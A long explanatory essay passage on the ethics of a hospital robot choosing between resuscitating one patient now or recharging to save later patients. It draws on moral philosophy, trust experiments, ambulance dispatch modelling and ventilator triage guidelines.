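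Żuradzki also describes a case in which Alice and one of four other women will die without help. A rescuer can save either Alice or the other woman in danger, but cannot find out beforehand which of the four that is. One woman lives and one dies either way, so any preference for saving Alice must come from her being identified. In the hospital, the equivalent would be that exactly one of the patients in R2 and R3 is certain to need help tonight, and the robot can help either that patient or the one in R1. Many people would still want the robot to stay with the patient in R1, but their reaction could also come from that patient being nearer or in danger sooner.

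The dispute has had practical consequences. In a debate about AIDS in Africa, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued for spending more of a limited budget on prevention, because the lives it saves are as real as those of people already ill. Others, including the philosopher Johann Frick, replied that these patients have a special claim even if treating them saves fewer lives.

### The case for statistical people

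One possible reason for giving statistical people less weight is that nobody in particular suffers when an agent fails to help them. Hare's *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012) begins by observing that many wrongs have a victim. For example, someone who ignores your SOS acts wrongly and also wrongs you. Hare says the article is about whether people who don't give to charity can take consolation in the thought that no person is worse off for it.

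This consolation depends on why the victim is unknown. After a mass vaccination, there may be no fact about who would have died without it, because too much else would have gone differently. Żuradzki reserves "statistical" for such people, as distinct from those who are unknown when the agent decides but can be identified afterwards.

The later patients in the recharge case belong to the second group, because they are anonymous for a few hours at most. The hospital has only three patients, so the robot already knows which two people may have the emergencies. If it stays in R1 and the patient in R3 then has a cardiac arrest, everyone can see whom it failed to reach. That patient's family could ask why the robot had no power left, and the hospital could not answer that nobody in particular was worse off.

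Another reason for discounting statistical people is that each usually gains very little. A safer road may reduce each driver's risk of death by one in a million, and some philosophers deny that such small benefits can outweigh a large one, however many people receive them. But a post on Oxford's Uehiro Centre blog points out that benefits to statistical people are not always small. A later patient's 0.63 chance of rescue is a large benefit.

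Neither reply refutes everyone who favours identified people. Żuradzki lists Hare himself among the philosophers who think that such a preference need not be irrational or wrong. Hare returned to the problem in an essay for *Identified versus Statistical Lives*, a 2015 collection edited by Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal that also contains Frick's argument about AIDS treatment. But if the preference is justified, the reason must be more than that a rescuer can point to one person and not yet to another.

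### Whether the numbers count

The philosopher John Taurek denied that there is any general duty to save the larger number. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), he discussed a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth of it each. Most people think the five should obviously have it. Taurek thought a rescuer may give it to the one. Pomona College's teaching notes *Do Numbers Count?* (2021) stress that he also allowed the rescuer to give it to the five. Taurek himself would toss a coin to give all six the same chance.

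Part of Taurek's argument concerns what people may do for themselves. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate ethics*, reconstructs it using a choice between saving the life of one stranger, X, and the arm of another, Y. If the choice were Y's, he would be permitted to save his own arm. The argument's next premise is that anyone else ought to do what Y ought to do, so nobody else can have a duty to save X's life instead of Y's arm. Taurek reasoned similarly that if the drug's owner needs all of it and may keep it, a stranger cannot be obliged to give it to the five.

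Parfit asks whether some difference between Y and everyone else could explain why everyone else ought to save X but Y need not. The obvious difference is that Y would be giving up his own arm, and morality often lets people refuse large sacrifices that they would have to impose if they were choosing between strangers. A robot has no arm or life at stake, so it cannot claim that permission for itself. It could claim the permission on behalf of the patient in R1 only by acting as that patient's agent, and it is supposed to serve all three.

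Few members of the public seem to share Taurek's view. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in neonatal intensive care, the overwhelming majority of respondents sent a lifeboat to save five people rather than one. This doesn't prove Taurek wrong, but it does mean that people who want the robot to stay in R1 probably have some reason other than a belief that numbers are irrelevant.

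Even if Taurek is right, leaving is not wrong. His view would permit the robot to stay or leave, and might recommend a coin toss, which would send it away half the time. According to the Pomona College notes, he also treated public institutions separately from individuals, using a case about people on a volcanic island. Véronique Munoz-Dardé asks in *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons* how numbers could matter in social policy if individuals have no obvious duty to save more people. A hospital's standing instructions to its robot are closer to a policy than to one stranger's choice, so even a follower of Taurek could accept a rule that the robot should leave to recharge.

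### Complaints before and after the event

A better argument for staying comes from contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this theory, an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf and cannot combine their objections. The agent therefore finds the strongest individual objection to each option and chooses the option whose strongest objection is weakest.

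A contractualist facing an uncertain outcome must decide when to measure people's complaints. Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for measuring them ex ante, by what each person could expect before the outcome is known. Others measure them ex post, by how people actually fare. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates the difference with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save them all but leaves every child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of no protection.

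If everyone receives the riskier vaccine, about a thousand children will probably die. Ex post reasoning favours the safe vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Ex ante reasoning favours the riskier one, because each child's complaint against it is only a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. Frick adds a third vaccine, which is certain to fail for a thousand children whom doctors can already name. His theory forbids using it, because each of those children has a full-strength complaint against certain death.

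Frick's case of the miners is closer to the robot's. Jones is trapped in a mine and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer for 100 other workers, reducing each one's risk of dying in an accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The safety work would save two lives on average. But Jones has the strongest complaint, because he would certainly die without the rescue, while each worker would forgo only a 2-percentage-point reduction in risk. Frick concludes that the rescuers should save him.

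In the recharge case, the patient in R1 stands to lose more than either later patient does, so a contractualist who compares complaints one by one would say the robot should stay. On this argument, leaving would wrong the patient in R1 whether or not anyone was watching.

Rüger points out that Frick's argument protects Jones because his complaint is the strongest, not because rescuers know who he is. This is awkward for anyone who wants the robot to put the patient in front of it first. Suppose that patient was so ill that resuscitation had only a 0.6 chance of success. A single later patient who stood to gain a 0.63 chance would then have the stronger claim, so according to Frick's theory the robot should leave.

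Ex post contractualists have a less definite answer. If a later patient dies because the robot was stranded, that patient's complaint is as serious as that of someone who dies in R1. When complaints are equally serious, Scanlon lets the larger number decide. But there is only a 0.49 chance that both later patients will need help, with a 0.42 chance that exactly one will and a 0.09 chance that neither will. Frick assumed that an ex post contractualist would treat the expected two deaths in the mine as certain and abandon Jones. Rüger replies that the chance of at least two deaths is only about 60 per cent, and that the theory doesn't require anyone to ignore the 40 per cent chance of fewer deaths.

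Zameska, in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives contractualists a further reason to favour the patient in R1. Contractualists want to justify actions to actual individuals. Somebody definitely occupies the position of dying in R1, but there may turn out to be nobody whom a stranded robot fails to save. Zameska gives priority to positions that somebody definitely occupies. This partly explains, without relying on sympathy, why rescuing identified people is appealing, though the priority should matter less as later deaths become more certain.

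### A rule everyone accepts and an act someone can reject

Ex ante contractualists face a different difficulty, because judging by people's prospects leads them to support a rule and later condemn following it. On the day the patients arrive, each has the best prospects if the robot follows a rule of recharging, so nobody has a complaint against the rule. Once someone collapses in R1, that person's prospects under the rule fall to nothing, and only staying satisfies the strongest claim.

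Frick's solution is to require every step of a procedure to be justifiable when someone carries it out. That keeps the robot in R1, but if everyone can foresee that the robot will never follow the recharging rule, each patient arrives with a 0.50 risk of death instead of 0.38.

Rüger gives an example against changing course in this way. Two equally good vaccines will each fail for a different thousand children, and a computer fault has hidden who they are. Officials choose one vaccine at random. Before they use it, they recover the list of children it cannot help. Switching to the other vaccine would spare those children only by sacrificing a thousand others whose names are still unknown, and Rüger thinks switching would be clearly wrong. In the hospital, likewise, the robot was always going to learn that some particular patient was the unlucky one. If learning who will lose out is no reason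 to abandon a vaccine that was only as good as the alternative, it is hard to see why it should be a reason to abandon a better rule.

A contractualist can answer that the patient in R1 never chose the rule and is now losing everything under it, but the same is true of the children on the list.

Rüger also argues that relying on prospects can reintroduce aggregation. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes and will shoot either at one box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thick glass will stop the bullets but leave the occupants disfigured. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10, disfigurement leaves someone at 9.5. If everyone can see who is in the vulnerable box, contractualists save that person. If the boxes are opaque, every hostage has an expected level of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the vulnerable box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on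 Frick's theory we would let the person in the vulnerable box die. Most contractualists would find this hard to accept, and so would many people who want the robot to stay. The argument from prior agreement has the same structure and may face the same objection, although in the hospital case lives are at stake whichever choice is made.

### Being there and having begun

Being in the room probably doesn't mean that the robot owes more to the patient in R1. If it were still in the hallway, but already certain that the request from R1 was for a resuscitation, it would have the same battery charge and the same chance of success, and the patient would be just as certain to die if it turned round. If turning round in the hallway seems less terrible than walking out of the room, the difference is probably in what the patient and any onlookers see.

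Special relationships can create duties, and University of Pittsburgh notes on Taurek mention a patient, along with a child, a mother and someone to whom one has made a promise. But the people in R2 and R3 are the robot's patients too. A doctor with three patients doesn't owe more to one of them because she is standing closer to him, and a robot that strands itself by staying with one patient may be failing in its duty to the other two.

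Having begun treatment is different if it has changed the patient's situation. A nurse who sees the robot start a resuscitation may go to help someone else. If the robot then leaves, the patient is worse off than if it had never come, and the hospital has caused that loss. The same is true if the robot interrupts treatment that is already keeping the patient alive, since it then takes help away rather than failing to provide it. Either fact could make leaving wrong even when it would save more people. Neither is part of the case Baum and colleagues describe, in which the robot has not started treatment and nobody has left because of it.

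### Changing the number and certainty of later patients

Changing the later emergencies affects the arguments from prior agreement and from complaints differently. The table keeps the 0.9 success rate and assumes that a charged robot could reach everyone. For prior agreement, it shows each patient's risk of death under the two rules. For ex ante complaints, it shows the largest loss any one person suffers if the robot leaves and if it stays. For ex post complaints, it shows the chance that at least two later patients need help.

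| Later patients | Prior agreement | Ex ante complaints | Ex post complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, each with a 0.7 chance of an emergency | 0.50 if it treats, 0.38 if it recharges: leave | 0.90 against 0.63: stay | 0.49: unclear |
| Two, both known and certain to need help | 0.70 against 0.40: leave | 0.90 against 0.90: leave, if numbers break ties | 1: leave |
| One, with a 0.7 chance | 0.40 against 0.54: stay | 0.90 against 0.63: stay | 0: stay |
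| A hundred, each with a 0.02 chance | 0.021 against 0.012: leave | 0.90 against 0.018: stay | 0.60: unclear |

When doctors know that the patients in R2 and R3 will both need resuscitation tonight, leaving is the better choice in every column. Someone who still wants the robot to stay must appeal to urgency or to the sight of a dying patient, and neither gives the other two patients a good reason to accept dying. Merely knowing their names makes no difference, because if each still has only a 0.7 chance of an emergency, the figures are the same as in the first row.

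With one later patient, every column favours staying. The robot would be abandoning someone with a 0.9 chance of rescue for someone with a 0.63 chance. Leaving would be wrong on any of the three arguments, and it would also save fewer lives in expectation.

Frick's theory has the most trouble with the last row, because adding more patients never strengthens any one patient's claim. If a thousand miners faced the same risk, 20 would be expected to die, and the theory would still favour Jones. According to Rüger, Frick admits that his theory then "goes too far" and that contractualists must also consider the total loss of life. The philosopher Tomi Francis objects more generally that judging by prospects gives identified people implausibly high priority over statistical ones. In the hospital, a hundred later patients with a 0.7 chance each would mean 63 expected rescues, and on Frick's theory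 the robot should still forgo all of them to treat the patient in R1, unless another principle overrides this.

With two later patients, the expected gain from leaving is much smaller, since leaving saves 1.26 lives on average and staying saves 0.9. A contractualist can reasonably hold that this gain is too small to override the stronger claim of the patient in R1, and that leaving is therefore wrong. The rule of rescue and the robot's presence in the room explain why leaving is so hard to watch, but they don't strengthen that claim. The patient's own consent would weaken it. If the hospital had explained the recharging rule when the patients arrived, and the person now in R1 had accepted it to lower their risk of death, that person would have much less reason to complain when the robot followed it.

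## Would people trust a robot that made this choice?

Baum and colleagues predict that people who saw the robot leave would not trust it. Experiments on similar choices only partly support this. People tend to distrust someone who would kill one person to save several, but the distrust mostly disappears when the death is a side effect of the rescue. People are also more willing to accept such choices from a robot than from a human.

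### Trust in people who sacrifice one to save many

In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) showed American participants two answers to the footbridge dilemma. One person approved of pushing, and the other refused because killing is simply wrong. The 195 participants in the first study rated the person who refused as far more trustworthy. The two average ratings were 1.07 standard deviations apart (*d* = 1.07), and psychologists conventionally call a gap of 0.8 large.

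Participants risk nothing by giving a rating, so Everett and colleagues also used a trust game. The participant receives a small sum and decides how much of it to send to a partner. The experimenters multiply the amount sent, and the partner chooses how much to send back, so sending money pays off only if the partner returns a fair share. The table shows the average share that participants sent in four dilemmas. The money was real in some versions and imagined in others.

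| Dilemma | Participants | Sent to a partner who refused to kill | Sent to a partner who approved | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a stranger off a footbridge to save five | 144 | 59% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Drop the stranger through a trapdoor to save five | 101 | 67% | 56% | 0.30 |
| Divert the trolley towards one worker to save five | 122 | 53% | 59% | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Kill a trapped soldier to spare him torture | 145 | 51% | 64% | 0.33 |

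A larger study, with 740 participants, compared the footbridge with the diverted trolley. Participants rated the person who refused to push as much more trustworthy than the person who would push (*d* = 0.89), but refusing to divert the trolley made almost no difference to rated trustworthiness (*d* = 0.05). When asked to choose a partner for the game, 64 per cent of participants who read about the diverted trolley preferred the person who would divert it.

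Everett and colleagues explain the difference by whether the plan uses the person who dies. Pushing the stranger works only because his body stops the trolley, whereas diverting the trolley would save the five even if the other track were empty. The recharge case is like diverting the trolley in this respect, because the robot's plan would work just as well if there were no patient in R1. If the explanation is right, leaving should reduce trust in the robot much less than pushing reduces trust in a human. But the robot, unlike the bystander at the switch, is there to look after the patient it leaves, and abandoning someone in one's care may damage trust for a different reason.

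The footbridge result itself is well supported. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists a successful replication by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, and researchers later found the same preference in a study across 22 countries. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) reports that the preference isn't universal. Even in the original studies, participants who approved of pushing mostly showed no preference between the two partners.

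### What people expect of robots

In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues asked 316 people, in two online experiments, to judge a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save four. Participants more strongly expected the robot than the human to make the sacrifice, and blamed it more for failing to. They blamed the human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot about equally either way.

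Later studies mostly agree. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a review by Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, describes a 2021 study by Komatsu and colleagues in which both Japanese and American participants judged a robot more harshly than a human for doing nothing. In a 2016 study by Malle's group, however, the difference appeared only when the robot did not look human. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments, from which the researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If so, the robot that recharges might get credit for the patients it saves later.

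In trolley experiments, saving more people requires action and the alternative is to do nothing, so participants who criticise a robot for letting four people die may only be objecting to its inaction. Sundvall and colleagues avoided this problem with a story about a lifeguard. Two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, all three end up in the sea, and the lifeguard has time to rescue either the motorboaters or the fisherman. The lifeguard is a human in some versions and a robot in others.

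Across eight experiments with 3,752 participants, people approved more of a robot that saved the one innocent fisherman than of one that saved the two people who had caused the crash. A web survey with about 19,000 respondents showed the same pattern. When all three victims were equally innocent or equally at fault, participants favoured saving two. Overall, they held robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm was most prominent in the story.

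The lifeguard's choice is closer to the recharge case than a trolley dilemma is, because the lifeguard kills nobody and must leave someone without help whatever it does. None of the robot's patients is to blame for being ill, so the relevant version is the one with equally innocent victims. The results for that version suggest that people could approve of a robot that leaves one patient to save two. But the lifeguard's three victims are all in the water already, and the experiments don't show whether people would approve if two were still on shore and might never need rescuing.

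### Robots that give moral advice

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, examined trust more directly in four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read advice either from humans or from AI systems. Each participant saw one advisor recommend sacrificing a person for the greater good and another advise against it, in dilemmas resembling the footbridge and diverted trolley cases.

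Myers and Everett found that participants were more averse to moral advice from AI than from humans, especially when the advice was utilitarian, although utilitarian advice also made them trust human advisors less. Participants also expected AI to give utilitarian advice. This is worse for the recharging robot than Malle's result suggests, because people can expect a machine to save the larger number of people and still distrust it for doing so. However, Starr and colleagues found in 2021 that people considered a robot advisor more trustworthy when it recommended the sacrifice. They used a variant of the trolley dilemma, whereas Myers and Everett used several dilemmas of two types, so the newer result is less likely to depend on the details of one story.

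Being utilitarian involves both a willingness to harm people and equal concern for everyone's well-being. *The costs of being consequentialist* (2018), another study from Everett's group, calls the second trait impartial beneficence. The robot in the recharge case mainly shows impartial beneficence, since it gives each of the two patients down the hall the same weight as the one beside it. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that participants in the 2025 studies preferred advisors who kept to moral rules, especially when the case involved direct harm. People may therefore distrust a robot that walks away less than one that recommends killing.

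### Robot nurses and unwilling patients

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues used a scenario closer to the hospital setting in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*. Participants read a story set in 2035 about a patient who refuses medication. A doctor has ordered the nurse, either a human or a robot, to make sure the patient takes it. The nurse has reason to think the drug is not absolutely necessary, and either forces the patient to take it or respects the refusal. Participants then rated the decision on ten seven-point items.

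In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a Finnish library rated forced medication 0.97 points lower when a robot nurse did it than when a human nurse did. The gap was 0.58 to 0.68 points in an online experiment with 981 participants and 0.56 to 0.70 points in a second library experiment with 267. It appeared again among 500 online participants, whether a human or an artificial doctor gave the order. When the nurse respected the patient's refusal, participants did not judge the robot more harshly than the human.

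People objected more strongly when a robot overrode a patient's wishes, rather than condemning robot nurses in general. The patient in R1 presumably wants to be resuscitated, so leaving might provoke the same extra disapproval. But the forced medication story has only one patient, whom the medication is meant to benefit. It cannot show how people would react if a robot disappointed one patient for the sake of others.

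Two other results suggest that onlookers might judge the robot harshly for reasons unrelated to how it weighs lives. Participants approved less of either decision if the patient died of a sudden illness the next day, even though the story did not connect the death with the nurse's decision. In R1, a death would follow directly from the robot's departure. Participants also approved less of a nurse who had been making mistakes at work, and onlookers could reasonably ask why the robot had let its battery run so low.

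Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged between 69 and 97. Many said that you could at least ask a human nurse for reasons. A 91-year-old woman said she would be on edge if she noticed that "the robot only thinks about itself". A robot that drives to its charging station while someone is dying would give that impression, even though it would be mistaken.

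### The identifiable victim effect

The prediction that onlookers would lose trust depends on their caring more about the patient they can see than about patients who may need help later. Schelling predicted that people would give more to an identified person than to statistical ones, a tendency psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave more than twice as much after reading about a seven-year-old girl in Mali as after reading figures about hunger in Africa.

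*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated the experiment with about 1,000 participants and found no difference. It also reanalysed earlier studies and found signs of publication bias, which arises when journals are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones. The donations in the replication were hypothetical, so it does not rule out an effect when people give their own money, but it does make the effect a poor basis for predicting how people would react to the robot.

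The replication is weaker evidence of how people react to seeing someone die. Unlike the other two patients, the patient in R1 is in danger now, in front of witnesses, while a donor only reads about a child in another country. Onlookers may well be shocked when the robot turns away, but the donation experiments give little reason to think the shock would last once they had thought about the other patients.

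### Whether distrust is a reason to stay

No participants in these experiments judged a robot that leaves one patient so that it can help others later. Researchers could test this directly by describing the ward to participants, varying whether the robot stays and whether the hospital had explained its policy, and asking participants if they would want that robot looking after them.

If the test confirmed the prediction, a complete calculation would count the lost trust against leaving. In the worked example, leaving saves 0.36 more lives on average than staying, so distrust reverses the result if it loses more lives than that on average. If the robot would otherwise save ten more people during its working life, even a 4 per cent chance that the hospital withdraws it after the incident is enough. Someone who believes in maximising expected utility can therefore agree with Baum and colleagues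 that nobody should build the robot that leaves.

Baum and colleagues reply that present machines are not full moral agents, and they also point out that people want "hard guarantees" in advance about what a machine will do. But the hospital and the designers are moral agents, and before the robot enters the ward they can estimate how much harm distrust would do. If they then forbid the robot ever to abandon a patient, the rule may be wise, but its justification is still that it has better consequences.

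A defender of leaving can also answer that the distrust might fade. The hospital could tell patients on arrival how the recharging rule improves their chances, and later publish how many people it had saved. Baum and colleagues cannot easily dismiss this, since they argue that explanations allow people to trust machines with good reason. Myers and Everett cite a 2021 study by Turpin and colleagues in which people considered utilitarian decision-makers less moral and less predictable than others, but the moral difference disappeared when the utilitarians seemed more predictable. A robot that follows a published rule is predictable. In PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, a report on a recent chatbot study, a researcher named Zhang likewise suggests that people want clear explanations and accountability when a machine recommends harming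 one person to save more.

But an explanation may not be enough to earn people's trust. Myers and Everett found that even participants who agreed with an AI advisor's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than they would with a human advisor. In one of the 2016 footbridge studies, participants judged people who approved of pushing as more moral if they said the decision had been very difficult than if they said it had been easy (*d* = 0.55), but didn't send them reliably more money. The benefits of recharging are also hard to see. Everyone on the ward will remember the patient the robot left in the morning, but a patient it resuscitates that evening may never learn that it had enough power only because it had left to recharge.

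In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation with Molly Crockett, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes the worry that someone who judges by consequences might, in some circumstances, break a rule when dealing with you. Patients who know the recharging rule would be right to think that the robot might leave them too, though they could rely on it to follow the rule that gave them the better chance of surviving when they arrived. If leaving still wrongs the patient in R1, patients' distrust is justified, but that wrong is a reason to stay whether or not anyone distrusts the robot. If leaving wrongs nobody, the hospital should try to correct the distrust, but may still have to keep the robot in the room for as long as the distrust causes more deaths than recharging prevents.

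Staying can also reduce trust. If the robot treats the patient in R1 and then stands in the hallway with a flat battery while the patients in R2 and R3 die, their families will ask whether anyone should rely on it. Baum and colleagues count only the distrust of people who see the robot leave. A fair comparison would also include the distrust of people who see it stranded. With two later patients, there is a 0.91 chance that at least one will need help the robot cannot give.

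## Does the same conflict arise outside thought experiments?

Ambulance dispatchers face a mild version of the recharge case. The nearest free ambulance can help the person who has just called, but once it leaves, the next caller in that area may wait too long. Hospitals face a harsher version when more patients need ventilators than there are ventilators available.

### Sending an ambulance or keeping it in reserve

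Ambulance dispatchers usually send the nearest free vehicle. *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, a scoping review, describes this "closest-idle" rule as widespread among both ambulance services and researchers. Many of them believe no other rule would do much better. *Dynamic ambulance dispatching* (Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei, 2016) tested that belief with simulations of the Utrecht region in the Netherlands.

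*Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning* (Jagtenberg, 2016), the doctoral thesis that includes this study, gives a simple example of how the closest-idle rule can fail. Two ambulances serve two towns and should reach every patient within 12 minutes. Nine in ten emergencies happen in Town 2. Both ambulances can reach Town 2 in time, but only ambulance 1 can reach Town 1 in time. Ambulance 1 is also the nearer one to Town 2, so the rule sends it there, and anyone who falls ill in Town 1 before it is free again waits too long.

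An emergency occurs every 45 minutes on average in this example. If ambulance 1 is away for 38 minutes, the average that Jagtenberg uses for Dutch ambulances, there is about an 8 per cent chance that someone in Town 1 calls in the meantime. Sending ambulance 2 avoids that risk. The patient in Town 2 waits somewhat longer, but still less than 12 minutes.

For Utrecht, Jagtenberg and colleagues modelled dispatch as a Markov decision process. A state records where an emergency has just occurred, if anywhere, and which ambulances are free. An action sends one of the free ambulances. The reward is 0 if it arrives within 12 minutes, −1 if it arrives later and −5 if no ambulance was free to send. In each one-minute step a new emergency may occur, and each busy ambulance has a probability of 1/38 of becoming free. The value of each state comes from applying this formula repeatedly:

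V_new(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × ( R(*s*, *a*) + V_old(*s*′) )

Here *s* is the present state, *a* the action, R(*s*, *a*) its reward and *s*′ a state that may follow. The term V_old(*s*′) makes the present decision depend partly on future patients. Like the robot's full battery, available ambulances in the right places earn no reward in themselves, but they make later penalties less likely.

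With eight ambulances and 217 postcode areas, the model has 55,808 states. With nineteen ambulances it would have more than 114 million, so for the larger fleet Jagtenberg and colleagues used a heuristic, a quick approximate rule. If any free ambulances can reach the patient in time, the heuristic considers only those, and it picks the one whose departure would least reduce coverage of the region. To measure coverage, it assumes that each ambulance is busy with probability *q*. An area with a share *d* of the region's emergencies and *k* ambulances within reach then contributes

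*d* × (1 − *q*ᵏ)

If *q* is 0.3, the first ambulance within reach adds 0.7*d*, the second 0.21*d* and the third 0.063*d*. The heuristic therefore tends to take a vehicle from an area that has others nearby.

In a simulation with nineteen ambulances and an emergency every ten minutes, the heuristic cut the share of late arrivals (those after more than 12 minutes) by about 18 per cent, from 5.3 to 4.3 per cent, but raised the average response time by 37 per cent, from 390 to 535 seconds. For every hundred patients, one fewer waits longer than 12 minutes, but the hundred together wait about four hours longer. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how quickly patients' chances of survival fall as they wait, which neither measure captures.

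One result from the eight-ambulance model closely resembles the recharge case. Part of the region lies within 12 minutes of only one base, so when that base's ambulance is busy, nobody can reach a patient there in time. Sending the nearest free ambulance could get help there soonest, but it would leave the whole east of the region without cover, so the model's solution is to send one from the west. Jagtenberg explains that the longer wait is no drawback on the chosen measure, since the ambulance would have arrived late anyway. Waits of 13 and 40 minutes both score −1, although the longer wait is worse for the patient. Following the model can therefore greatly lengthen an identified patient's wait to give a small benefit to people who may never call.

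That result depends on the utility function. When the researchers instead rewarded short average response times, the model's response times were very similar to those under the closest-idle rule. They don't recommend their heuristic over that rule. Jagtenberg expects that decision-makers will prefer to send the nearest ambulance, because some patients wait a very long time under the heuristic.

Counting future callers does have benefits, though. Jagtenberg, van den Berg and van der Mei (2017), in *Benchmarking online dispatch algorithms for Emergency Medical Services*, compared dispatch rules with a policy based on perfect knowledge of future emergencies. Sending the closest idle ambulance led to about 2.7 times as many late arrivals as perfect knowledge, and a heuristic that considers where emergencies are likely led to about 1.9 times as many. The heuristic thus closes nearly half the gap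 without anyone knowing who will call. Fire services face the same problem. Usanov, van de Ven and van der Mei (2019) point out that always sending the closest fire engine can leave gaps in coverage for later fires.

However, none of the Utrecht policies ever leaves an urgent caller without help for the sake of later ones. The model requires the dispatcher to send an ambulance whenever one is free, so it never compares sending one with sending none. Without that requirement, maximising the expected score could wrongly leave some patients without an ambulance. If sending nobody scored −1, the same as a late arrival, it would never be worth sending an ambulance to a patient it could not reach within 12 minutes, because keeping it at the base would score no worse and would leave it free for other calls.

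Dispatchers sometimes hold ambulances back from people who can wait. Jagtenberg mentions that some services queue low-priority calls when few vehicles are free. A caller with a sprained ankle may wait so that an ambulance is available for a possible cardiac arrest. In the recharge case, however, the present patient's need is as urgent as any later patient's could be.

### The duty not to abandon a patient

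Professional codes give doctors considerable freedom to choose patients, but much less to leave them. *Right to Choose Patients and Duty Not to Neglect* (Lagay, 2001) summarises the American Medical Association's (AMA) rules at the time. Physicians could choose whom to serve, although they were supposed to do their best to respond in emergencies. But "once having undertaken a case, the physician should not neglect the patient."

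The code has kept this distinction. The AMA (2016) lists continuity of care among the patient's rights, meaning that a doctor will not stop treatment the patient still needs without sufficient notice and reasonable help in arranging an alternative. The AMA's *Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship* (2022) requires a doctor who is considering withdrawing to tell the patient early enough for them to find another doctor, and to help transfer care when appropriate.

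Leaving without notice can also have legal consequences. HCMS's *Patient-Physician Relationship*, a guide for doctors in Texas, explains that the state medical board's rules treat ending a patient's care without reasonable notice as abandonment.

These rules mainly cover ending a professional relationship, not leaving during an emergency. They allow a doctor to leave if the patient has a fair chance of getting care from someone else. The robot cannot meet that condition, because a patient in cardiac arrest has no time to look for another rescuer and the case includes no nurse who could take over. By analogy with the codes, the robot should stay. The AMA's opinion on withdrawing contains no exception for a doctor who could save more people elsewhere.

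The codes restrict what a doctor may do to a patient she is already treating, but don't require her to minimise the number of patients who go without treatment. If she misses a later emergency because she stayed with a dying patient, she has not withdrawn from anyone's care. The same reasoning applies to the robot even if, as a defender of recharging could argue, the people in R2 and R3 are its patients too.

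The AMA also expects doctors to warn patients at the start of care about any foreseeable obstacles to continuing it. A hospital would meet that expectation if it explained its recharging rule to patients when they arrived, but a patient would still need another rescuer when the robot left.

### Taking a ventilator from one patient for another

In a severe shortage, hospitals may relax the duty to continue treatment and use triage, sorting patients by how urgently they need treatment and how likely it is to help. *Allocation of Ventilators in a Public Health Disaster*, by Powell, Christ and Birkhead, describes how New York State prepared for a shortage of ventilators. The ethical framework includes both a duty to care for patients and a duty to steward resources. The clinical guidelines propose withholding ventilators from some patients and withdrawing them from others.

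New York State first drew up guidelines for allocating ventilators in 2007 and revised them in the Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), so hospitals had a policy to consult when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. New York City also produced crisis-care guidance for the pandemic, whose ethical principles emphasise outcomes for the whole population.

The city's guidance sets out what triggers crisis standards of care and provides for a triage committee or officer, rather than leaving a doctor to decide at the bedside that someone else needs the ventilator more. The triage protocol has three steps: exclusion criteria, an estimate of the patient's risk of death, and time trials. The estimate uses the SOFA score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing. In a time trial, a patient receives a ventilator for a limited period, and staff then reassess whether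 the patient should keep it. The guidance also covers how staff should discuss withdrawing a ventilator with patients and families.

This is a real exception to the rule against abandonment, but it would not clearly justify the robot leaving R1. A protocol that ranks patients by their individual prospects favours the person most likely to benefit. In the worked example that is the patient in R1, and the robot leaves only because the later patients' chances add up to more. It is also easier to justify moving a ventilator to someone who already needs it than reserving it for someone who may fall ill tomorrow, because the current patient would certainly lose it and the future patient may never need it.

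Even under detailed rules, taking equipment from one patient for another may save fewer lives than planners expect. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* applied the guideline to patients from the spring 2020 surge. In the simulation, 94.8 per cent of ventilator rationing came after a time trial. Of the patients who lost a ventilator at that stage, 43.1 per cent had used one for at least seven days and had a favourable SOFA score that had not improved. An estimated 60.6 per cent of this group would have survived if they had stayed on the ventilator. When the simulation was run with revised triage categories, 25.3 per cent of the patients selected for rationing would have survived with a ventilator.

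Those deaths have to be compared with the number of lives saved by giving the ventilators to other patients, which is uncertain. *How common SOFA and ventilator time trial criteria would have performed*, another simulation, calls for further research on the recipients' survival to find out whether the guidelines would save more people overall.

Baum and colleagues avoid this difficulty by stipulating that the robot's probabilities are well founded. A hospital would have to show that they were. If the chance of each later emergency were 0.4 instead of 0.7, charging would save 0.72 lives on average and treating the patient in R1 would save 0.9. A robot that still used 0.7 would abandon someone with an excellent chance of survival and save fewer people on average.

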